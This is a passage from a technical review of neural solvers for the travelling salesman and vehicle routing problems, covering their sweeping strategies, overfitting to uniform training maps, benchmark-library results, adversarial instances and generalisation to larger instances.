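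Because this measure averages over maps, a solver that went clockwise on half of them and anticlockwise on the other half would show no direction, even if each of its tours went steadily round. The result therefore shows that POMO and the Attention Model have a fixed direction, but not that other solvers' tours are less orderly.

The second measure uses rings of points. A rubber band stretched around all the points on a map would touch only the outermost ones, which form the convex hull. Removing these and repeating the process gives a second ring, and so on to the middle. Askari and colleagues grouped the rings into bands by depth and counted an oscillation each time a tour left the outermost band, went more than about halfway in and came back out. With ten bands, the tour would have to reach at least the sixth.

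Both solvers oscillated much more often than the others, and the difference grew with map size. Kwon and colleagues had remarked in a footnote that neural solvers choose points "in an orderly fashion", but they did not measure this.

The habit resembles the sweep algorithm, a classical method that visits points in order of their polar angle (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*). A route that goes steadily round a map has to pick up both inner and outer points, so it will tend to swing in and out. But the resemblance is loose, because Askari and colleagues measured angles from the starting point, which can be anywhere on the map.

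One experiment tested whether POMO relies on its starting point to choose a route. Partway through a tour, the researchers replaced the starting point's embedding with that of another visited point. Even when the substitute lay in nearly the opposite direction, about 96% of the remaining points stayed in the same relative order. In the same test on the Attention Model, fairly early in its tours, only 35% to 63% stayed in order, depending on the substitute's direction. The two solvers behave similarly, but apparently from different internal causes.

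### What happens on clusters

On an evenly scattered map, a solver can sweep round the points without making its tour much longer than necessary. If it misses a point, another part of the tour will probably pass nearby, and the average step in a 100-point tour is only about 0.08 of the square's width. On a clustered map, if the solver leaves a cluster before finishing it and the next cluster is 0.3 widths away, going back for the missed point and returning adds about 0.6 widths, or 15% of a tour 4 widths long.

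Askari and colleagues blame such needless jumps between clusters for the solvers' poor results on clustered maps. They do not count the jumps directly, but they count the places where a tour crosses itself and report how often a tour visits the points of the convex hull in the wrong order. An optimal tour on a flat map does neither. Two crossing lines can always be replaced by two that do not cross each other and are shorter in total, and a tour that takes the hull points out of order has to cross itself somewhere.

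These are the results for 100 points. LEHD, a solver included for comparison, learned from solved examples and looks several steps ahead. It also trained only on uniform instances.

| Solver | Test maps | Optimality gap | Crossings per tour | Tours with hull points out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | Uniform | 4.35% | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| Attention Model | Clustered | 41.40% | 13.61 | 39.81% |
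| POMO | Uniform | 0.85% | 0.06 | 0.08% |
| POMO | Clustered | 7.00% | 1.19 | 8.26% |
| LEHD | Uniform | 0.57% | 0.03 | 0.63% |
| LEHD | Clustered | 1.49% | 0.36 | 12.71% |

All three solvers do worse on clustered maps than on uniform ones. POMO's optimality gap is eight times as large, and its routes cross themselves about 20 times as often, while LEHD's gap grows by less than a percentage point.

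Whether a tour visits the hull points in order is a poor guide to its length. On clustered maps, LEHD gets the order wrong more often than POMO but still produces much shorter tours. On uniform maps of 500 points, the Attention Model gets the order wrong in only 1% of tours but has an optimality gap of 21%, while LEHD gets it wrong in 15% and has a gap of 1.6%. A tour that visits the hull points out of order is not optimal, but the mistake may add very little length, and a tour that visits them in order can still be inefficient everywhere else.

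A rotation test gives clearer evidence of overfitting, because turning a map does not change its best tour. Askari and colleagues solved each map at six angles and took the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. For POMO, this difference averaged 1.7 percentage points on uniform maps and 11.6 on clustered ones, compared with 4.8 and 80.0 for the Attention Model. Some of the difference may come from points that rotation moved outside the square the solvers trained on, which can happen at three of the six angles.

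POMO tries many starting points and flipped copies of each map. Askari and colleagues argue that this works because it compensates for a rigid strategy, giving the solver many chances to find a version of the map that suits its sweep.

Clusters worsen results less in vehicle routing. With 100 customers, POMO's gap was 2.98% on uniform instances and 5.49% on clustered ones. This may be because the vehicle's limited capacity breaks the solution into short routes, which limits how far a sweep can go wrong.

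### Whether the network or the data is to blame

The network's design may contribute to the rigidity. In the Attention Model and POMO, the encoder computes the embeddings once, before the first choice, and the decoder uses them unchanged until the tour is finished. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* that the embeddings must therefore suit every situation that could arise along the way. Late in a tour, they still contain information about points that no longer matter, which a small decoder has to filter out.

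To test how robust the embeddings are, Huang and colleagues took vehicle routing problems with 100 customers and gave the encoder another 100 that the decoder did not have to serve. POMO's gap rose from 1.00% to only 1.88%. They conclude that the embeddings contain most of the information needed, but that the decoder is too simple to use it well. However, the extra customers were evenly scattered too, so the experiment does not test whether the embeddings are equally useful on clustered maps.

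Some evidence suggests that a solver can recognise clusters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to a similar solver. Some features responded to points on the convex hull, others to points in dense regions, and others to lines separating groups of points. These are correlations, so they don't establish whether the solver uses the features when it chooses the next point.

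LEHD performs better than POMO on clustered points, but either its network or its training could explain why, so comparing the two cannot show how much the network matters. LEHD has a larger decoder that recomputes the embeddings at every step. It also learned by imitating good solutions, while POMO learned from rewards. Askari and colleagues kept each solver's original training method because switching would have required a substantial redesign.

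### Retraining on clusters

Changing the training data while keeping the network the same gives a cleaner test. Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps and report substantial gains on all seven of the distributions they tested. Their claim refers to a graph of results for 500 points, where it is correct. At other sizes, the picture is different:

| Points per map | Clustered maps, original POMO | Clustered maps, retrained | Uniform maps, original POMO | Uniform maps, retrained | Distributions improved, out of 7 |
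|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.41% | 3.37% | 5.27% | 3.60% | 7 |
| 50 | 5.26% | 1.72% | 0.87% | 2.34% | 1 |
| 100 | 7.00% | 2.61% | 0.85% | 3.18% | 3 |
| 200 | 14.59% | 7.72% | 4.22% | 7.83% | 1 |
| 500 | 43.54% | 24.71% | 34.01% | 24.56% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 66.42% | 37.36% | 51.84% | 36.95% | 7 |

Retraining always helped on clustered maps. With 100 points, the size on which the original solver trained, retraining cut the gap on clustered maps from 7.00% to 2.61% but raised it on uniform maps from 0.85% to 3.18%. Retraining improved results on uniform maps only when they had far fewer or far more than 100 points. One interpretation is that the original POMO fitted uniform maps of about 100 points very closely. Far from that size, what it had learned no longer worked well even on uniform maps, so retraining could do little harm.

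The exact figures are less certain for two reasons. The original POMO is the version its creators released, while Askari and colleagues trained the clustered version themselves, so one may be better trained than the other. Also, on maps of up to 500 points, the clustered version's hull-order error rates are all whole percentages, while the other solvers' rates have two decimal places, which suggests that Askari and colleagues tested it on only about 100 maps per distribution and the others on thousands. The loss of more than two percentage points on uniform maps is probably too large to be chance, but one of the three improvements on 100-point maps, from 4.77% to 4.66% on a mixture of clustered and uniform points, could easily be chance.

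LEHD showed the same trade-off at 100 points. Training on clustered maps reduced its gap on those maps from 1.49% to 0.45% but raised its gap on uniform maps from 0.57% to 0.85%. The trade-off is therefore not limited to reinforcement learning.

Retraining also changed POMO's strategy. The solver still swept around as before, but it now alternated between the inner and outer points of one cluster before moving to the next. Askari and colleagues take this as evidence that the training distribution shapes the strategy and that the solver treats each cluster as a separate small problem. This is their strongest evidence about POMO's strategy because they changed the training data and observed the effect.

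The retrained solver swung in and out within clusters even more than the original did, yet its tours on clustered maps were much shorter. This suggests that the swinging itself is not the fault. The problem seems to be swings that leave a cluster. One could test this by preventing the original POMO from leaving a cluster until it had visited every point there, and measuring how much of the gap disappeared.

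Bi, Ma and colleagues (2022) had found a smaller version of the trade-off four years earlier in *Learning Generalizable Models for Vehicle Routing Problems via Knowledge Distillation*. They tested POMO on 10,000 maps per distribution, using all its starts on eight flipped or rotated copies of each map. This gave 800 tours to choose from on a map with 100 points. At that size, a solver trained on uniform maps had gaps of 0.17% on uniform maps and 1.97% on clustered ones. A solver trained on clustered maps had gaps of 0.41% on uniform maps and 0.29% on clustered ones. Its gap on uniform maps was only 0.24 percentage points larger than the first solver's, perhaps because choosing the best of 800 tours hides many of a solver's mistakes.

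In vehicle routing with 100 customers, training POMO on clustered instances did not worsen its performance on uniform ones. Its gap on uniform instances was 0.93%, against 0.95% for the solver trained on them, and its gap on clustered instances was 1.28%, against 2.34%. With 50 customers, however, there was again a trade-off, as training on clusters raised the gap on uniform instances from 0.80% to 1.16%.

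## Routing solvers on real benchmark instances

Maps with computer-generated clusters are still artificial. Researchers working on conventional solvers have long compared their algorithms on shared libraries of instances, such as the towns of a country or the points of a chip design. In their February 2026 survey, Ba and colleagues ran 17 neural solvers on these libraries and also ran 16 of the solvers on uniform points. The two evaluations give very different impressions of the solvers.

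### The same solvers in two evaluations

The usual evaluation used uniform TSP instances with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points. Each solver ran at the sizes and settings its creators had reported, so some used a separate model for each size. Every solver that builds a tour from scratch beat nearest neighbour and random insertion, two simple rules that involve no learning. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited point. Random insertion takes the points in random order and inserts each one where it lengthens the tour least.

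The new evaluation used 228 TSP and 110 CVRP instances with up to 100,000 points. The TSP instances were 98 chip designs, 81 from the mixed library TSPLIB, 27 national maps and 22 computer-generated clustered maps. Each solver used a single model throughout and always took its most likely choice, without also trying flipped copies of the map. If a solver's creators had released several models, Ba and colleagues reported the one that did best on the benchmark, which slightly favours the solver. They counted an instance as unsolved if the solver ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a solution more than twice as long as the best known one.

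These are the average optimality gaps on the TSP:

| Solver | Uniform, 1,000 points | Uniform, 10,000 points | Benchmark, 1,000 to 10,000 points | All benchmark instances | Solved, out of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BQ | 2.3% | – | 19.0% | 14.0% | 164 |
| LEHD | 3.1% | – | 20.1% | 16.2% | 186 |
| L2C-Insert | 4.8% | 7.8% | 18.1% | 16.8% | 228 |
| SIL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 228 |
| L2R | 4.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 8.1% | 228 |
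| Random insertion | 13.1% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 14.1% | 228 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.0% | 23.9% | 26.7% | 25.9% | 228 |
| LKH-3 | reference | reference | 0.01% | 0.03% | 228 |

On uniform maps of 1,000 points, BQ, LEHD and L2C-Insert beat random insertion by 8 to 11 percentage points, but on benchmark instances of 1,000 to 10,000 points they lose to it by 3 to 5 percentage points. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020) had already used insertion rules as a baseline for learned solvers to beat on large maps, and several recent solvers still fail to beat it when the points are not uniformly distributed.

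The ranking of solvers also changes. L2R, which narrows each choice to a few candidate locations, is two points worse than BQ on uniform maps of 1,000 locations but ten points better on the benchmark instances. Someone choosing between the two by uniform score would therefore pick the one that does worse on the benchmark.

Results are better on the 69 benchmark instances with fewer than 1,000 points. BQ, LEHD and L2C-Insert have gaps of 4.4% to 5.0%, compared with 10.6% for random insertion. But LKH-3 finds practically optimal tours for these instances in about eight seconds on average. Neural solvers have a clearer speed advantage on the largest instances, where L2R takes two and a half minutes on average and LKH-3 takes about four hours. However, L2R's tours are 8.5% longer than the best known ones, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3.

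### Averages over different instances

BQ's overall gap of 14.0% averages only the 164 instances it solved, so it can't be compared directly with random insertion's 14.1%. BQ solved 68 of the 69 small instances, 92 of the 109 medium ones and 4 of the 50 large ones. With the same mix of sizes, random insertion's average gap would be about 13.4%, which is better than BQ's. If BQ's gap on the instances it failed to solve had matched its average for each size group, its overall gap would be about 22%.

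A solver's average gap can improve when it solves fewer instances. NeuOpt, which repeatedly modifies a complete tour, has one released model that solved 36 of the 228 instances with an average gap of 12.4%, and another that solved 46 with an average gap of 19.9%. Ba and colleagues reported the second because they ranked models by the number of instances solved and used the gap only to break ties.

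### Vehicle routing and the choice of classical solver

Of the 110 CVRP instances, 100 come from Set X, a collection that imitates real customer patterns, and the other ten come from a collection of very large problems. Ninety-nine of the 110 have fewer than 1,000 customers.

| Solver | Average gap | Solved, out of 110 | Gap on the six largest | Solved, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLD | 4.6% | 107 | 11.3% | 3 |
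| ICAM | 5.3% | 104 | – | 0 |
| L2R | 8.5% | 110 | 11.1% | 6 |
| SIL | 36.2% | 76 | 10.8% | 6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 20.4% | 110 | 11.8% | 6 |
| HGS | 0.85% | 110 | 7.9% | 6 |
| AILS-II | 0.68% | 110 | 1.6% | 6 |

SIL's average gap is 16 points worse than nearest neighbour's, and the true difference is larger because the average leaves out SIL's 34 failures. All of them are on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, which SIL normally handles in a few seconds, so it is unlikely to have run out of memory or time. Its solutions were probably more than twice as long as the best known ones. Counting each failure as a gap of 100% would raise SIL's average to 56%.

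SIL's released models were all trained on instances with at least 1,000 points, so small instances are outside their training range. That can't be the whole explanation, because SIL's gap on small TSP instances is only 8.6%. Vehicle capacity limits may also contribute, since training often uses one fixed capacity and benchmark instances vary in how tight the limit is.

The best neural solvers do much better than this, but still perform worse on benchmark instances than on familiar ones. *Constraints Matrix Diffusion based Generative Neural Solver for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) similarly reports an average gap of over 5% under distribution shift for solvers that choose one customer at a time.

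HGS and AILS-II are conventional solvers. Papers on neural solvers often use HGS as a baseline, but Ba and colleagues point out that recent work on conventional solvers uses stronger baselines. The choice of baseline matters for large instances. With 1,000 rounds of solution improvement, SIL's gap on the six largest instances falls to 7.4%, just below HGS's 7.9%. A paper that compared SIL only with HGS could report beating the state of the art, although AILS-II reaches 1.6% with the same time limit as HGS.

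### Size, layout and greedy choices

Ba and colleagues conclude that neural solvers probably overfit a narrow training distribution, and that the poor results are not evidence of a fundamental limitation. Their two evaluations alone can't establish this, because they differ in several ways.

The new evaluation also changed how solvers use their networks. GenSCO had a gap of 0.03% on uniform maps of 1,000 points when it used 2-opt, a conventional procedure that shortens a tour by replacing two of its connections at a time. The new evaluation switched 2-opt off, and GenSCO's gap on medium-sized instances was 35%. These figures don't show how much of the increase comes from the instances.

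Greedy decoding, which takes only the most likely choice, also handicaps solvers designed to revise their tours. LEHD can repeatedly remove part of a tour and rebuild it. A thousand rounds cut its gap on medium-sized instances from 20.1% to 10.9%, and a similar procedure cut SIL's from 9.8% to 2.6%. With this procedure, SIL took 48 minutes per instance on average, whereas LKH-3 took under 11 minutes and came within 0.01% of the best known tours. But greedy decoding cannot explain why the gaps grew for BQ, LEHD, L2C-Insert and L2R, because these solvers used it in both evaluations.

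Size is harder to rule out. The BQ paper reports no results for 10,000 points, so BQ's rise from 2.3% to 19.0% could partly reflect larger instances. L2R and L2C-Insert allow a cleaner test because both have results on uniform instances with 1,000 and 10,000 points, the two ends of the medium-sized range. L2R's gap is 4.5% at 1,000 points and 4.8% at 10,000, but 9.2% on the benchmark instances in between. L2C-Insert's gaps are 4.8%, 7.8% and 18.1%, respectively. Size alone would not produce larger gaps in the middle of the range, so layout must matter. The benchmark instances are also slightly harder for random insertion and nearest neighbour, which involve no learning, but their gaps grow by only one to three percentage points.

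Another way to separate the two is to change the layout of the training data and keep its size fixed. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation*, had a language model write programs that generate realistic-looking maps. They kept the programs whose maps most improved a solver's results on a set of benchmark instances, then used them to give POMO and LEHD further training on maps of 100 points. Neither network changed. The table gives the gaps on TSPLIB instances:

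| Points per instance | POMO, original | POMO, realistic maps | LEHD, original | LEHD, realistic maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 4.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 to 1,000 | 15.0% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 64.8% | 43.1% | 11.3% | 6.1% |

Better layouts removed about three quarters of POMO's gap on the smallest instances but only a third on the largest, so size probably explains much of the remaining gap. They removed nearly half of LEHD's gap on the largest instances. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Zhu and colleagues used 48 of the 70 test instances to select the programs. They also appear to compute each gap from average tour lengths, which gives instances with long tours more weight and makes their figures hard to compare with those of Ba and colleagues.

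L2R and L2C-Insert both trained on uniform points and solved all 228 TSP instances, but L2R's gap is half as large. Narrow training data can't explain such differences. Ba and colleagues note that L2R, ICAM and ReLD all build distances between points into their networks, and that every solver that completed the full benchmark limited the options it considered. The network's design therefore affects how much harm narrow training data does.

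### Solvers that never received a reward

BQ, LEHD and L2C-Insert learned by imitating good solutions, without reinforcement learning. On medium-sized TSP instances, their gaps are 18% to 20%, while four solvers trained by reinforcement learning (ICAM, ELG, INViT and L2R) have gaps of 9% to 18%. This failure evidently can occur without reinforcement learning. The solvers also have different networks, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning reduces the gaps.

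Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained the same network with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. The supervised version learned to predict each next point of an optimal tour, and the other version learned with REINFORCE from the length of its own tours. All the maps were uniform, so the experiment tests a change of size but not of layout. They built tours with greedy choices and with beam search, which keeps up to 1,280 promising partial tours at each step.

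| Points in training | Points at test | Supervised, greedy | Reinforcement, greedy | Supervised, beam search | Reinforcement, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 32.3% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 18.0% |
| 50 | 100 | 9.7% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 10.6% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 48.7% | 13.9% | 8.0% | 2.4% |

With greedy choices, the network trained by reinforcement learning did better than the supervised one in every case, including on maps of the size used for training. With beam search, the supervised network did better on 100-point maps after training on 50 or 100 points, but it still adapted worse to the larger changes in size. On maps of 150 to 500 points, the reinforcement learning network did relatively better with every kind of search, although neither network came close to the optimum.

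The experiment has a flaw that probably favours reinforcement learning. The supervised network trained on the same million maps 100 times, because optimal tours take time to compute, while the reinforcement learning network received new maps throughout. Some of the supervised network's errors may therefore come from memorising its training maps. The earlier *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had also found that imitating optimal tours generalised worse than learning from rewards.

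Together, these results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning causes the failure on benchmark instances. If anything, it seems to make solvers less sensitive to instance size. Reinforcement learning from tour lengths and supervised learning from finished tours both reward good performance only on the training maps, so a solver trained either way can overfit the distribution of those maps.

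### Instances designed to fool a solver

Benchmark libraries contain only the instances that people happened to collect. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) searched for difficult instances directly by adding points to an ordinary map where they would most mislead a particular solver.

The obstacle is that adding a point can change the optimal tour, and finding the new one is normally expensive. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by allowing only additions for which they can prove the answer. If d is the distance between two points, visiting a new point Z between A and B adds

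$$\Delta(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B)$$

to the tour. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old optimal tour and Δ(P,Q) is smaller than Δ(A,B) for every other pair of points. Then the new optimal tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

To see why, let L be the length of the old optimal tour and consider any tour that visits Z between a different pair of points, R and S. Removing Z leaves a tour of the old points, which is at least L long, so the full tour is at least L + Δ(R,S). Inserting Z between P and Q in the old optimal tour gives L + Δ(P,Q), which is shorter. For example, if P and Q are 0.10 apart and Z is 0.06 from each, the detour is 0.02. If the detour for every other pair is more than 0.02, the new optimal tour has length L + 0.02.

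The attack starts with randomly placed points that satisfy this condition. It then follows the gradient of the solver's error to move them, and discards any that end up violating the condition. Geisler and colleagues used it on two supervised solvers:

- ConvTSP predicts which connections belong to the optimal tour. Five added points on maps of 20 were enough to push its gap above 2%. For comparison, farthest insertion, another simple rule, has a gap of 2.3% on ordinary maps.
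- DTSP answers yes or no to the question of whether a tour below a given length exists. When the length was 2% above the optimum, so that the correct answer was yes, five added points made it answer wrongly in most cases.

The solvers trained on maps of 20 to 40 points, and a 25-point map is within that range, so the errors must come mainly from where the added points lie. But a gap of just over 2% is small compared with the benchmark results, and the attack searches for the worst case, which may be rare in practice.

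The same researchers found a larger effect in a solver that decides whether a logical formula can be true. One step of the attack, changing at most 5% of the formula's terms, cut the solver's accuracy on formulas that can be true from 79% to 26%. Random changes cut it only to 74%. Further training on attacked formulas raised accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 54.0% and also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary formulas.

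Geisler and colleagues argue that, in principle, a sufficiently powerful network can become robust without losing accuracy on ordinary instances, because every altered instance still has a known correct answer. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, found that POMO is also vulnerable to such attacks, and that training it on attacked maps made it more robust but worse on ordinary ones. They attribute this trade-off to the network's limited capacity. To address it, they trained several copies of POMO together, with another network assigning maps to the copies for training, and this improved results on both kinds of map.

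That robustness carried over only slightly to benchmark instances. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, three such copies had a gap of 23.4% on TSPLIB and 21.4% on Set X, compared with 26.7% and 21.5% for ordinary POMO. The 100-point maps that make POMO fail may have little in common with the larger library maps it fails on. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) studies such attacks on problems with several competing objectives.

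### Training on the customers a solver will serve

In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) argue that no solver can do well on every kind of instance, so the main test should be how well it fits the distribution it trained on. For example, a delivery company that serves the same shops every week may not need a solver that can also handle chip designs. They created fixed sets of 200 to 10,000 locations and drew 100 at a time to make each training and test instance. Individual locations therefore recur across instances, and there is no distribution shift between training and testing.

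Neural and classical solvers had the same time limits, from 0.7 to 50 seconds per instance. BQ, with beam search and a simple improvement procedure, came within 0.2% of LKH-3 on all four TSP test sets drawn from 10,000 locations, even at the shortest limit. On the three drawn from 200 or 500 locations, its results at that limit ranged from 0.01% better than LKH-3 to 3.1% worse.

The most striking result from Thyssens and colleagues is that some neural solvers beat HGS on vehicle routing, by up to 4.2%. This happened on only one of seven test sets, and a mistake in the set-up seems at least as likely as a genuine win. They evaluated each solver only once. LKH-3 and HGS, two very different solvers, were within 0.2% of each other on that set after 50 seconds. For the neural result to be right, both would have to be about 4% from the optimum on instances with only 100 customers. But in benchmark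 tests by Ba and colleagues, HGS averaged 0.29% above the best known solutions for instances with up to 1,000 customers.

The benefit of recurring locations is also uncertain. Thyssens and colleagues compared three neural solvers trained on a fixed set of locations with versions trained on new locations from the same general distribution. The solvers trained on the fixed set did better in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

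## Instances larger than those seen in training

Library instances usually differ from a solver's training instances in both layout and size. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues were the first to study size alone systematically, in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2022). They trained small networks on maps of 20 to 50 evenly scattered points and tested them on maps of 10 to 200 points.

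Some design choices strongly affected performance on maps larger than those seen in training, even though they made no difference within the training range. One was how the encoder combines information from a point's neighbours. The researchers connected each point to the nearest 20% of the others, which gives about 10 neighbours on a 50-point map and 40 on a 200-point map. If the encoder adds up the neighbours' features, the total is roughly four times as large on the bigger map, and later layers receive numbers unlike any in training. Taking the average or the maximum avoids this. On large maps, an encoder that added the features did worse than one that ignored neighbours. The usual form of batch normalisation, which reuses averages stored during training, also did worse than no normalisation.

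Networks trained on maps of 20 to 50 points did well across that range, but on larger maps they did no better than networks trained only on 50 points. A network trained on 100 points did badly on much smaller maps, even though these are easy to solve. It seems to have fitted that size rather than learned to solve maps of any size up to it.

### How quickly solvers degrade

Askari and colleagues tested solvers trained on 100 points over a wider range. These are the optimality gaps on uniform instances, with each solver taking its most likely choice at every step:

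| Solver | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, TSP | 8.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 21.0% | 34.8% |
| POMO, TSP | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 34.0% | 51.8% |
| LEHD, TSP | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Attention Model, CVRP | 12.7% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 10.7% | 21.9% | 63.9% |
| POMO, CVRP | 66.3% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 9.1% | 40.0% | 301.7% |
| LEHD, CVRP | 5.7% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

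POMO's vehicle routing results are the clearest sign of fitting to one problem size. Its gap is smallest at 100 customers and grows on both smaller and larger problems, reaching 66% at 20 customers. POMO easily beats the Attention Model on 100-point maps but loses to it on maps of 500 and 1,000 points. The two solvers have the same basic network, so POMO's more effective training may have fitted it more closely to 100 points.

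There are at least three reasons why more points cause trouble. First, attention spreads over more candidates. Suppose one point is relevant and its attention score is 5 higher than that of every other point. Its share of the attention among n points is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + (n-1)}$$

The share is 60% for 100 points but only 13% for 1,000. To keep it at 60%, the network would have to raise the score advantage to 7.3, which it was not trained to do.

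*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) compares two encoders trained on 100-point maps, an ordinary transformer and one that first passes information between near neighbours. Both attended most strongly to nearby points on new 100-point maps, but only the second still did so on 1,000-point maps.

Second, the points in a larger instance are closer together because they fill the same square. The average distance from a random point to its nearest neighbour is about 1/(2√n) of the square's width, or 0.05 for 100 points and 0.016 for 1,000. A solver that learned to compare steps of around 0.05 has to distinguish points about three times closer together, whose coordinates and embeddings are almost the same.

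Askari and colleagues found that retraining LEHD on clustered maps of 100 points reduced its gap on uniform 1,000-point maps from 3.2% to 1.8%, but increased its gap on uniform 100-point maps. Clusters contain many short distances, so training on them may have prepared LEHD for the closer spacing of points in larger maps. The researchers suggest instead that clusters teach a solver to treat each region as a separate small problem.

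Third, an encoding computed only once, at the start, becomes outdated as the route is built. The Attention Model and POMO never update their embeddings, so when 100 points remain on a 1,000-point map, the embeddings still contain information about the 900 already visited.

### Encoding the remaining problem again

BQ and LEHD address the third problem by re-encoding the unsolved part of the instance at every step. Suppose a tour started at A and has reached D after visiting B and C. The order in which it visited B and C doesn't affect the rest of the tour, because the solver still has to find the shortest path from D through the unvisited points to A. If the tour visited ten points between the start and the current point, about 3.6 million orders lead to the same remaining problem.

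*BQ-NCO* (2023), which introduced BQ, expresses this using bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every move from one has a matching move from the other, with the same reward, and the resulting states are also bisimilar. Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller decision process, called a quotient. The paper proves that a relation is a bisimulation exactly when the original and merged processes match step by step. A solver can therefore discard the order of the visited points without losing any information it needs.

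LEHD applies the same idea with one encoder layer and six decoder layers. At each step, the decoder recomputes the embeddings of the start, the current point and the unvisited points. Training on 100 points therefore includes remaining problems of every size up to 100, so the last 100 choices on a larger map involve numbers of points that occurred in training.

Davidovitch and colleagues ran the released models, trained on 100 points, on much larger instances. On the TSP, BQ's gap was 1.2% at 500 points, 2.3% at 1,000 and 24.0% at 10,000. LEHD's gaps were 1.5%, 3.1% and 27.3%. Both models cope well with ten times as many points as in training, but at 10,000 they do worse than random insertion, which had a gap of 14% in Ba and colleagues' tests. Re-encoding removes outdated information, but the first choice among 10,000 points still involves 10,000 candidates at unfamiliar distances. BQ did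 better on vehicle routing with 10,000 customers, where its gap was 9.1%.

Re-encoding is also slow. LEHD's decoder compares every pair of remaining points at every step, so its total work grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. In the same tests, it took about 0.8 seconds per map with 1,000 points and more than 10 minutes with 10,000.

### Several moves ahead

LEHD may also scale better because it takes more than the next move into account. Askari and colleagues tested this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity which point the solver would choose a certain number of steps later. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the fifth of LEHD's six decoder layers. The last column covers only steps at which LEHD did not choose the nearest unvisited point, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting a run of nearest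 neighbours.

| Steps ahead | 100 points | 500 points | 500 points, next choice not the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 43.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 20.4% | 17.4% |

For POMO and the Attention Model, accuracy was nearly perfect one step ahead but fell sharply after that. This suggests that the models do not represent later moves, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can detect.

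A probe can find information that the solver never uses, so the researchers also changed LEHD's representations directly. At each step, they considered the alternative route that would start with LEHD's second most likely choice. They slightly strengthened the signal for future visits in the representations of the points two to five steps along that route, without changing those of the immediate candidates. This made LEHD more likely to choose the alternative. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did changes to points much further along the route.

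In a second experiment, which needed no probes, the researchers moved the later points of the alternative route closer together, which shortened that route. LEHD again shifted towards it, while POMO shifted much less.

LEHD's route also depends on where the tour has to end. Replacing the starting point's embedding with that of a point in nearly the opposite direction hardly affected POMO's sweep, but it tended to make LEHD visit the remaining points in reverse order. LEHD's new order matched the original for 39% of the points and the reverse for 54%.

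These interventions are good evidence that LEHD uses information about later moves, but they do not establish that this is why it handles larger maps. LEHD and POMO differ in their training as well as their networks, and a horizon of four or five moves covers at most 0.5% of a 1,000-point tour.

### Concentrating on near neighbours

ELG, ICAM and L2R use the fact that the next point in a good tour is usually close to the current one. A small neighbourhood on a 1,000-point map looks much like one on a 100-point map, apart from its scale.

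- ELG combines two policies, one global and one local. The local policy sees only the nearest points, with positions measured from the current point and rescaled. Neighbours 0.05 away on a small map and 0.016 away on a large one can then look the same to it.
- ICAM builds the distances between points and the size of the instance into its attention scores. Far-off points count for less, and the effect can grow as the number of points rises.
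- L2R reduces the candidates before choosing. Ba and colleagues describe this as "distance-based search space reduction".

Limiting attention to a fixed number of candidates keeps it from spreading over more points as the map grows. With 20 candidates, the relevant point in the earlier example gets 89% of the attention, whether the map has 100 points or 10,000. But the best next point may not be among the candidates, for instance when the solver has finished a cluster and has to cross a gap.

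This fits L2R's nearly constant gap between 1,000 and 10,000 uniform points in Ba and colleagues' evaluation. Davidovitch and colleagues found a similar pattern for INViT, another solver built around neighbourhoods. Its gap was 4.4% at 500 points, 5.1% at 1,000 and 6.6% at 10,000. BQ was clearly better than INViT at 500 and 1,000 points but far worse at 10,000. Restricting a solver to neighbourhoods seems to reduce quality somewhat near the training size but make it decline much more slowly as instances grow.

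The best way to choose each point's neighbours depends on what the network uses them for. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues found that connecting each point to a fixed percentage of the points in the encoder improved results on larger maps, but connecting it to a fixed number did not. With a fixed number, each connection covers a shorter distance as the map fills up. Information then takes about three times as many steps to cross a map with ten times as many points, but the encoder has the same number of layers. This problem does not arise in a decoder that only has to pick the next point.

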